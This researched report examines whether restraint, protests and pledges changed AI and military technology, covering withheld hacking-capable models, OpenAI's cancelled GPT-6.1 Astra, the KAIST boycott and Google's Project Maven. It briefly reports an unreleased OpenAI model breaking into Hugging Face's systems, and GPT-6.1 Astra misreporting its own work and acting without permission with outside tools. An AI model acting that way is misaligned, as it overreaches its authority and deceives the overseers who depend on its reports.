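Anthropic's lead over other closed laboratories was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. AISI said the two models accounted for some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. That doesn't prove the models were equal, but it suggests that a similar level of skill would have been on sale by the end of April, with whatever safeguards OpenAI chose, even if Anthropic had kept Mythos to itself for a year.

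Open developers took longer to catch up. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3, due at the end of July, was 95 days behind on general ability, a gap that goes back to the release of GPT-5.5 in late April. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the score of Fable 5.1, a successor to the first public version of the Mythos class. So the general ability that Anthropic withheld in April was probably free to download within about seven months.

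Progress in hacking is harder to date. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. But Fable is the version whose hacking skills Anthropic deliberately limits, so beating it does not mean matching Mythos. Counting back Barry's six to seven months from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. By that estimate, the defenders' head start over free models had lasted at least four months when GLM-5.3 appeared, and perhaps a good deal longer. Their head start over people willing to get around a commercial model's safeguards was much shorter.

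### What open developers hold back

A company that publishes a model's weights can exercise restraint only before it releases them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, gave it to selected security partners, and postponed the release of the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Much of the risk came from Z.ai's decision to train the model specifically to find vulnerabilities.

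It then published the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The two-week delay was long enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but far too short for most organisations to install the fixes. It is still interesting because an open developer in China chose a staged release when American policy put little pressure on it. The White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

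The best argument for Z.ai's openness is that Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 itself to investigate an attack. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing in the summer of 2026, and safeguards blocked the leading American models from helping with the investigation. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

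Both have a point. The Hugging Face case shows that restrictions can hinder a legitimate defender during an attack, and that a verification scheme does little for a defender who hasn't already enrolled. But Hugging Face was an unusually skilled victim, and most others could not have responded as it did.

Developers of biological models have gone further by leaving material out of the training data. In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a California nonprofit, and its partners released Evo 2, which predicts DNA much as a language model predicts words. They trained it on genomes from across the living world but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale had taken a similar precaution in 2024 with the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

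Arc's motive for the omission is clearer than the motives in the other cases. Arc published Evo 2's weights, code and training data, so it was hardly protecting a product, and the omission made the model less useful to some of the scientists Arc wanted to help.

The precaution partly worked. As released, Evo 2 performed poorly on the viruses its developers had left out, as intended. But anyone can train an open model further, and Black, Hanke and colleagues reported in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) that doing so could restore some of the missing ability. The omission therefore stops casual misuse and makes deliberate misuse harder, but it won't reliably stop a skilled group. Keeping the weights private as well would have been a stronger safeguard, but many more researchers would have lost the benefit of the model.

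### OpenAI's cancelled release

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 were unusual because the company worried about what its models might do unprompted, as well as what users might do with them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to better isolate and monitor its systems. It also put off its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

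Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause. Days earlier, it had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, so pausing was expensive for OpenAI. But OpenAI had just had an embarrassing accident and would have needed to repair its systems regardless of its principles.

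The pause delayed the next model only briefly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to customers in its Daybreak programme and then more widely, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). By then OpenAI had begun requiring models to pass a test of alignment (how reliably a model does what people want) before even its own staff could use them.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said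 it had got worse in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI gave up sales of a stronger model that was almost ready, and it seems to have done so for safety. The commercial and safety reasons overlap, since few businesses want an assistant that misreports its own work, and another accident before a share sale could have been ruinous. But companies routinely release unreliable software and repair it later. OpenAI cancelled the whole version on grounds that its own researchers had raised, which is good evidence that staff can change what their employer ships through what Hirschman called "voice", or objecting from within.

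The effect on what got built was much smaller. OpenAI said it would focus on making later models safer, and expected them to be even more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, noted in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Users therefore waited one or two months longer than planned for an improvement on GPT-6, though they may have waited no longer for GPT-6.2 than they would have anyway.

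OpenAI wrote that November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. If so, the requirements may matter more than the cancellation, because they apply to every later model. Jain told reporters that the company wanted development to be safe both internally and when it shipped a model to users, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Both matter, because cancelling a release keeps a model from customers but the model still exists, and the break-in at Hugging Face had come from an unreleased OpenAI model.

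### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, eleven days after the cancellation, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

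The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something they shouldn't, and a company can enforce a real rule in a way that frightens employees who have broken no rules. Deciding between the accounts would require the messages to METR, the wording of the policy, and some idea of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff outside the safety teams. There is no public evidence that the dismissals were related to GPT-6.1.

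They could still affect the next such decision. OpenAI's managers could cancel GPT-6.1 because researchers tested it and reported what they found. If the researchers' letter is right about the mood at the company, some of their former colleagues may now hesitate to raise a similar objection, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

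## The KAIST boycott and the pledges against autonomous weapons

In 2018 a group of AI professors threatened to stop collaborating with KAIST, one of South Korea's leading research universities, because it had opened a military AI centre with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. None of the professors worked at KAIST, whereas the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 worked for OpenAI. KAIST's president replied within hours, and the professors called off the boycott five days after announcing it.

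They feared that the centre would help to build lethal autonomous weapons, which Belfield defines as systems that can select and kill targets autonomously.

### The request and the reply

The dispute began with a newspaper article. Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, reported that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part, and Hanwha hoped to finish four tasks by the end of the year:

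- a command system that used AI;
- navigation software for an unmanned submarine;
- a training system for aircraft crews;
- a technique for tracking objects.

Jun also described AI weapons in general, such as self-steering missiles and armed quadcopters. He did not say the centre would build either, but some later reports treated his examples as its projects, so part of the alarm was about weapons nobody had announced. The projects the centre had announced were still military, and one of them, object-tracking software, can help aim a gun.

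Toby Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, and heard nothing for two weeks. He then proposed a boycott, according to Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*. The open letter came out on 4 April, and *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces it in full. Its signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until Shin gave assurances that "the Center will not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

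Most reports say more than 50 researchers signed. The press release announcing the end of the boycott gives 56, but the published list has 57 names, from 30 countries. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Nobody on the list worked in South Korea.

Shin replied that KAIST had no intention "to engage in development of lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". He added that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The signatories had asked about one centre, but he answered for the whole university. The wider scope matters because, according to KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence*, the university had recently set up joint centres with two other defence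 companies, Poongsan and LIG Nex1, which the open letter did not mention.

Nobody defined "meaningful human control". According to the Taipei Times (2018), Walsh told reporters that KAIST had made "two significant concessions", but he wondered how anyone could control an unmanned submarine that was underwater and out of contact. He consulted the other signatories, and they ended the boycott on 9 April, the day UN talks on autonomous weapons resumed in Geneva.

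### What KAIST gave up

KAIST probably gave up nothing it had planned to do. When it described the centre's work in April, it listed the same four tasks that Hanwha had announced in February. *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018) reported that KAIST also said it would keep working with Hanwha and would not stop its defence research. Hsu's headline that the boycott threat had terminated the project was wrong.

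The university changed its publicity, taking the news of the centre's opening off its website and introducing Hanwha Systems as an "IT firm" in a press release. Jun (2018) reports in *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* that the university launched a subcommittee on AI ethics in June. Walsh also spoke at a public forum on 21 June at the university's invitation.

The public record does not show what became of the Hanwha centre. KAIST's history of its defence institute lists the October 2017 agreement that created the centre but mentions no results or closure, and its entries stop in 2021. It is also unclear whether the centre finished its four tasks. Russell had told Hsu that many signatories wanted to monitor KAIST to see whether Shin's declaration meant anything. If they did, they do not seem to have published what they found.

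KAIST's other military work is better documented, and it grew. The table draws on KAIST's own pages for all but three items. Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration* is the source for the 2020 agreement, The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology* for the Autonomy Hub, and KED Global for the army centre's move.

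| Year | Military work at KAIST after the boycott |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Agreement with the navy, six weeks after the boycott ended |
| 2019 | An army AI cooperation centre, and selection for a seven-year research centre on defence AI |
| 2020 | Three-year AI research agreement with Hanwha Systems |
| 2021 | A laboratory for swarms of unmanned systems |
| 2023 | Autonomy Hub, a centre with Hanwha Aerospace on self-driving military vehicles |
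| 2023 | The army's research centre for future technology moves to KAIST |

None of these descriptions mentions a weapon that chooses its own targets, so KAIST may well have kept its promise. But the promise was easy to keep, because Shin ruled out a kind of finished weapon, and a university mostly supplies parts and trained people. The Autonomy Hub, for example, planned to develop software that finds a route over rough ground and copes with radio jamming. An army could use the same software in a supply truck or an armed vehicle.

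### What Hanwha has built since

On 4 September 2026 Hanwha Aerospace, a sister company of Hanwha Systems, signed a contract to mass-produce the Arion-SMET, an unmanned vehicle for South Korea's army and marines. It carries supplies and can follow a soldier by itself. At a demonstration that month it also had a machine gun on a remote-controlled mount, which stayed trained on a target while the vehicle moved. According to *Korea's 1st unmanned military ground vehicle gets ready for battlefield* (Bahk, 2026), the company's head of research on unmanned systems said that AI could detect and track targets but that the operator had to decide to fire.

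The 2018 signatories had asked for this kind of human control, but there is little reason to credit them with it. Hanwha was not a party to Shin's promise. An army also has its own reasons to keep a soldier in charge of a gun, since software can mistake a friend for an enemy. In February 2018, before the boycott, Jun had reported that the United States took the same position. KAIST's part in the vehicle is also uncertain. Hanwha was collecting driving data with the Arion-SMET when it opened the Autonomy Hub, but there is no public report that software from KAIST went into the production model.

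Hanwha wants to have six unmanned ground vehicles by 2030, including a combat vehicle of about 30 tonnes, and to be able to convert its howitzers and rocket launchers to run without a crew by 2029, according to 최 (2026), in *한화, K9·천무 무인화 추진…2030년 UGV 풀라인업 구축*. A vehicle without a crew need not be autonomous, because soldiers can drive it and fire its weapons from a distance. Hanwha Systems is developing an air defence system based on AI. Lee (2026) reported in *Hanwha chair calls for stronger defense AI capabilities* that the group's chairman told the company in September to strengthen its work on military AI.

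As far as outsiders can tell, the boycott didn't change anything Hanwha built. It led KAIST to make a promise, set up an ethics committee and perhaps become somewhat more cautious about which projects to accept.

### The letter of 2015 and the pledge of 2018

The boycott came out of a longer campaign. In July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They argued that such weapons, unlike nuclear ones, needed no rare materials, so every major army could mass-produce them cheaply. They warned that the weapons would eventually reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. According to Belfield, about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed by 2020. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk also backed the letter. The signatories asked governments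 to act but promised nothing about their own work.

They made such a promise in July 2018, three months after the boycott. The Future of Life Institute (2018), which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, announced a pledge signed by more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals. DeepMind signed, as did its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*. It was the first time these campaigners had individually promised not to develop autonomous weapons, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018).

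The signatories agreed that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine". They promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone who did. The pledge covered only that kind of weapon, so a company that signed could still sell an army software for recognising vehicles, or build a drone that a soldier fires. DeepMind's signature did not commit its parent company, Google, which had published its own pledge on weapons a month earlier. DeepMind staff were still objecting to military work in 2026.

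The pledge has no means of enforcement, but its bigger weakness is that most of its best-known signatories were unlikely to build weapons anyway. They were research laboratories, universities, scientific societies and a few robotics firms. The biologists' pause of 1974 worked partly because the people who could do the experiments had signed the letter. Hanwha and its competitors had not signed the pledge, and they could hire engineers who hadn't either.

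### The UN talks and the weapons now in use

Countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In late 2013 they agreed to take up the subject, and in November 2017 they began formal talks. The process predates the 2015 letter, though Belfield credits AI researchers with key roles in starting it.

The talks have still produced no rules. Before the review conference of November 2026, a coalition of 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft text by the end of that year (Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks*, 2026, summarising a Guardian report). Russia, the United States and Israel were among those that resisted a timetable for binding rules. The conference ran overnight into 21 November, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.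 Delegates instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The instrument may or may not be legally binding, and the 128 member countries will continue discussing it until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

The convention works by consensus, so one country can block the rest. Ray Acheson, a disarmament campaigner, wrote in November 2017 that most states were ready to act but a minority prevented it. The supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the countries that blocked these talks could refuse to join.

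*UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that supporters of a treaty pointed to AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. "AI-powered" can describe software that suggests targets to an officer, a drone that steers itself towards a target its pilot has chosen, or a weapon that picks the target itself. Only the last fits Belfield's definition, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a person approved a particular strike. Some systems are much older than the current argument. In 2018 Hsu noted that sentry guns and missile defences could already track and fire automatically, although armies typically kept a person in charge of the final decision.

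### Could a boycott or a pledge have done more?

The boycott had a clear target, a specific demand and a penalty for refusing. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory, according to Crowder (2018). That is a fair complaint on behalf of KAIST's other researchers, who had done nothing wrong. But a boycott of the centre alone would have put little pressure on KAIST, because the signatories were unlikely to collaborate with the centre anyway. KAIST answered the wider threat within hours, after leaving Walsh's private letter unanswered for weeks.

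The boycott's weakness was that the signatories asked for assurances, which KAIST could easily give. Once they had them, they had no reason to continue. Russell thought this was the best they could hope for, short of KAIST giving up the contract. He was probably right that KAIST would have refused to give it up, since it said publicly that it would keep working with Hanwha. But the signatories could have asked for something in between, such as an annual public list of the centre's projects or an outside reviewer. KAIST might have refused, citing military secrecy, but then the signatories would at least have known how little they could check.

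Defenders of pledges say the main aim was never to stop a particular project. Bengio told Hsu that the most important side effect of a boycott was educating people, governments and organisations about the moral issues, and a pledge can do that too. Belfield wrote in 2020 that the AI community had put autonomous weapons firmly on the international agenda, though it had not won a ban or blocked military research. He thought the campaign's prospects looked similar to those of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns at the same stage.

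Support among governments did grow. In April 2018, 22 countries backed a pre-emptive ban, and by late 2026 more than 70 supported starting negotiations on a legal instrument. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because agreeing to negotiate is easier than accepting a ban. Charities, the Red Cross and the war in Ukraine presumably had some influence too, so the researchers deserve only part of the credit. The remaining problem is that Russia and the United States understand the proposal and don't want it, and more publicity is unlikely to change that much.

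The better argument for pledges is that they stigmatize the weapons, and Hanwha's history partly supports it. Norway excluded the group from its state investment fund in 2008 because it made cluster munitions, which an international treaty bans but which South Korea has not given up. When Walsh raised this in 2018, a spokesman for Hanwha Systems denied that his company produced them and said that the parent company did. So stigma had lost Hanwha an investor and led one of its businesses to distance itself from the weapons, but ten years later the group was still making them. The campaign against cluster munitions also had the support of a treaty and targeted a weapon that outsiders could identify. An autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remote-controlled one, and a software update might turn one into the other, so it is much harder to shame a company for building it.

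## Google and Project Maven

In April 2018, while the professors were boycotting KAIST, thousands of Google employees asked their company to stop working for the US military. They had more leverage than the professors because they could leave the company doing the work, and its rivals wanted to hire them. By June, Google had agreed to let its contract for Project Maven lapse. The programme continued without Google and became the Pentagon's flagship system for finding and choosing targets.

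### What Google supplied

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. On 26 April that year Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to develop software that would pick out objects such as people and vehicles in the footage. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it, expected an analyst to review two or three times as much video with the software, according to SD Québec's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018). He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

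Google won part of the work that September through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The Intercept described the arrangement as an attempt to conceal Google's role. Google built object-recognition models with TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about Maven in 2026, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor also hoped Google would build "a kind of Google Earth for war", a digital map showing what the software had found.

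Google told its staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. Internal emails put it at $15 million and showed that executives hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). The Intercept gives the larger figure as an annual sum. The executives also saw Maven as a way into much bigger government contracts. Because the emails predate the protest, they are good evidence that Google would have tried to expand its military work without it.

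### The protest of 2018

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed Google's role in March 2018. Google replied that the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Employees circulated a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". More than 3,000 people had signed by April. That month Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees at a meeting that Google would draft ethical principles before taking on any more such work, according to Fortune (2018).

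About a dozen employees had resigned or were resigning by mid-May, as Gray (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. Some objected to the project and others to how management was handling the objections. By June the petition had more than 4,000 signatures, and over 700 academics had signed a separate letter.

On 1 June Greene told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 with "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Less than a week later, Google published its AI Principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies mainly meant to injure people or directly help others injure them, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

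Google did less than the petition had asked. It finished the contract instead of cancelling it, and gave up weapons but not all "warfare technology". Its own principles would arguably have let it keep Maven, since the principal purpose of software that labels trucks in a video is not to cause injury. Google also did not rule out other military contracts. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, said in 2019 that the decision had concerned "a discrete contract", according to FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven*.

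### Who took over the work

Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until its contract ended, and another company then kept them running, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. Manson told The Wire China that this company was Xnor.ai, a small startup. Ali Farhadi, one of its founders, was Redmon's co-author on the YOLOv3 report, which had raised concerns about military uses of computer vision.

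Google didn't cut all its ties to Project Maven. In 2019 Walker told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service, according to an email that The Intercept obtained. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. In early 2020 Apple bought Xnor.ai and ended that company's work for Maven, which finally removed Google's algorithms from the programme.

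According to DatacenterDynamics, Microsoft began a Maven-related contract worth about $30 million in 2019, and Amazon began one worth about $20 million in 2020. Together, the contracts were worth more than five times the $9 million Google had admitted to. Google's exit may not account for all of this business, since Cukor had recruited Microsoft early on and the academics' 2018 letter mentioned similar contracts already in place at both companies.

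Replacing Google was fairly easy because many firms wanted the work. More than 100 had attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017. After Google's announcement, over a dozen large defence firms offered to take over, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The intermediary contractor, ECS Federal, also stayed in place and went on recruiting and dropping suppliers as the programme needed, so losing one did not require starting again.

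### How Palantir came to lead Maven

Palantir, a company that combines and analyses data for governments and businesses, was not part of Maven at the start. Cukor had used its software in Afghanistan in 2011. When Google decided to leave, he flew to see Palantir's engineers and asked them to build the display he had wanted from Google. They were reluctant, because they wanted to analyse the data rather than make what Manson calls "a fancy user interface". But they built a pilot in six months, in competition with a few other organisations, and it became the Maven Smart System.

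The system puts drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on a single map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, software marks possible targets, and a user can select one, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach, order a strike and watch the result. Cukor's successors have gone well beyond labelling objects in video. Manson says the founders always had targeting in mind, though they avoided the word for several years, even in internal discussions. The protesters had a more accurate idea of where Maven was heading than Google's public statements gave.

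The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find targets for the Ukrainians, sending them as many as 267 in a day. In 2023 the Pentagon published a notice justifying its purchase of Palantir's software for Maven without competition, as Poulson (2023) reported in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*.

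In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million. The five-year contract was to extend Maven to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands, according to Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. A year later the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to more than $1 billion, and NATO had bought its own version. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the budget, by the end of September. In August he directed $244 million to Palantir through 2027, according to Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*.

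The number of Maven users rose from about 20,000 in May 2025 to 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, doubling roughly every seven months. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes the last two figures to a Pentagon official. Another official said at the same conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. That is about 340 a day, though the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and what commanders decide to attack. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

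### Did the protest delay Maven?

The 2018 protest is unlikely to have delayed the object-recognition software much. Google worked on the project until March 2019, another company kept its algorithms running, and Microsoft started its contract the same year. Maven also expanded to more than 60 sites during 2018.

The map display is a better candidate for a delay. Google had been on the project for about nine months when it announced it would leave. If it had spent all that time on the display, and Palantir had then started from nothing and worked at the same speed, the protest would have delayed Maven by nine months. But Cukor never got the team he wanted from Google, so Google may have made little progress, and Palantir had a pilot within six months. A fair estimate of the delay is zero to nine months, and the low end is more likely.

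Congress kept backing Maven. In March 2018 it gave the programme $131 million for that fiscal year, although the Pentagon had asked for only $31 million, as Doubleday (2018) reported in *Omnibus hands $100M increase to Pentagon's artificial-intelligence 'pathfinder'*. In August Executive Gov (2018) reported that the amount authorised for the next year had risen by 580 percent, from $16 million to about $109 million. That rise is partly an accident of accounting, not simply a show of support after Google's exit, because Congress authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another. The $109 million was slightly less than Congress had already provided for 2018. By fiscal 2021 it was authorising $250 million, according to Defense Daily.

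Pentagon officials minded losing Google. Work said he was "alarmed", according to The Washington Times (2018), and an internal memo warned that the department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative". But they worried mostly about the next project. Chris Lynch, who recruited technical experts for the Pentagon, said that without the industry's best people, the department would pay someone "far less capable" to build a worse product. In November 2019 Jack Shanahan, the general who had directed Maven, said that Google had given it tremendous support and "products we were very pleased with". He did not complain of lost time, though he had reason to be polite, since he was sharing a stage with Walker and hoped to work with Google again.

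In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians. A member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that they would have been alive if nobody had delayed the effort to use AI to analyze drone video, and he blamed the resistance at Google. This claim is hard to believe. Such software might have spotted civilians near the target, but it cannot tell whether the driver of a car is a terrorist. By 2021, Maven had also had more than two years to develop and deploy it without Google.

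Maven also had many technical problems unrelated to Google's staff. Special operators in Somalia, who got the first version in 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. Even after they started using it again, more than half of its detections were wrong. Military volunteers labelled training images badly, and some scrawled expletives on them. Algorithms trained on desert footage fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, and in Ukraine they failed to recognise tanks. Google's engineers might have fixed some of these problems sooner, but they would have needed the same data.

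The protest had a clearer effect on Pentagon policy than on the software. Officials had been discussing whether to tell weapons engineers more plainly that the rules allowed autonomy, and the protest stopped those talks, at least for a while. The department also asked an advisory board of technology executives and experts to draft ethical principles for military AI, and in 2020 it adopted principles based on the board's advice. These did not stop Maven from growing. Soon after the controversy, the Pentagon also began exempting the project from freedom of information requests.

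### JEDI and Dragonfly

While its staff were protesting against Maven, Google was also pursuing JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It withdrew in October 2018, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The missing certifications suggest that Google might not have won the contract anyway, so it may have given up little by withdrawing.

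Google stayed out of the Pentagon's largest cloud project for four years, but its absence made no visible difference to what the Pentagon got, because nobody built the project in that time. Microsoft won the contract, known as JEDI, in 2019, but the Pentagon scrapped it in July 2021 after years of wrangling with the technology companies (Nix and Capaccio, 2021). In December 2022, the Pentagon divided a replacement worth up to $9 billion among Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle (Copp and O'Brien, 2022).

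Dragonfly was a prototype search engine for China that would hide results the government censored. Leaks from inside Google made it public in August 2018, and about 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more say in such projects. Jack Poulson, a researcher, resigned. He later investigated military contracts and uncovered the Microsoft and Amazon deals on Maven. In December Pichai told Congress that Google had "no plans to launch in China", and in July 2019 another executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

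Staff probably contributed a good deal to that. Besides the leaks and the letter, Google's privacy reviewers reportedly objected that the Dragonfly team had bypassed them, and the team then lost access to search data it relied on. But American politicians and generals were attacking Google too. Joe Dunford, the country's top military officer, criticized companies that worked in China but refused to work for the US military. Google would also have needed Beijing's permission, which it might never have got.

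Google did not launch Dragonfly, its planned censored search engine for China. This kept one specific product from being released but changed little about censored search in general, because people in China already had censored search engines from Chinese companies.

### How Google returned to defence work

Google started rebuilding its defence business long before it changed its principles. In 2020 it hired Josh Marcuse, who had managed the Pentagon's AI ethics review, and won a cybersecurity contract from the Pentagon's innovation unit. In 2021 it took on Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

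Technology companies also learned to avoid another protest like the one over Maven. Manson says they responded by putting government work in separate units and hiring veterans, who were comfortable with it. This lets an engineer who objects work elsewhere in the company, but it also means that her refusal no longer leaves the project short of staff.

Staff also found it harder to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) that Google afterwards cracked down on internal communication and closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. She added that layoffs had weakened employees' position across the industry. She had left Google by then, so she did not witness all of this directly. Still, a current DeepMind researcher told the same reporter that many colleagues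 had not heard about Google's newest military contract.

In February 2025 Google removed the promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. The weapons clause had lasted six years and eight months. In 2026 Google agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

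Manson's reasons for the industry's change of mind include rivalry with China, the war in Ukraine and the arrival of large language models. These would have put pressure on any pledge, but Google's staff were also less able to defend the company's, and they had never had a formal say over it.

### Who gained from Google's exit?

Some people see the protest as a veto that worked. Beatrice Nolan writes that it forced Google to give up Maven and made the company wary of any American defence work. The emails about a $250 million business support this view, because they suggest that Google gave up something it really wanted. There is no public evidence that Google has supplied AI to Maven since 2019. The veto was limited, though. Google let the successor use its cloud service and was selling cybersecurity to the Pentagon within about a year of leaving Maven. The veto may not last much longer either.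 Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon was considering Google, xAI and OpenAI to replace Anthropic's model, Claude, in Maven.

Kraus thinks the episode mainly shows that the work went elsewhere. He points out that Google's algorithms ended up in Afghanistan after all the outrage, and that Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place. He is right about Maven as a whole, but the replacements were not all equally willing, since Apple dropped the work as soon as it bought Xnor.ai. If several more suppliers had done the same, Cukor might have had a real problem. The Tech Workers Coalition tried to arrange something like this in 2018 by asking Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to refuse Maven too, but its petition had only about 300 signatures by late July.

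The protesters may have helped create a new kind of defence company. The best evidence is Palantir, whose business with the Pentagon seemed to be winding down in 2018. One person on the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life". Cukor preferred Google for the display and turned to Palantir when Google dropped out. He already knew and admired Palantir, so he might have brought it in eventually, but without the protest it would probably have had a much harder time winning the central role.

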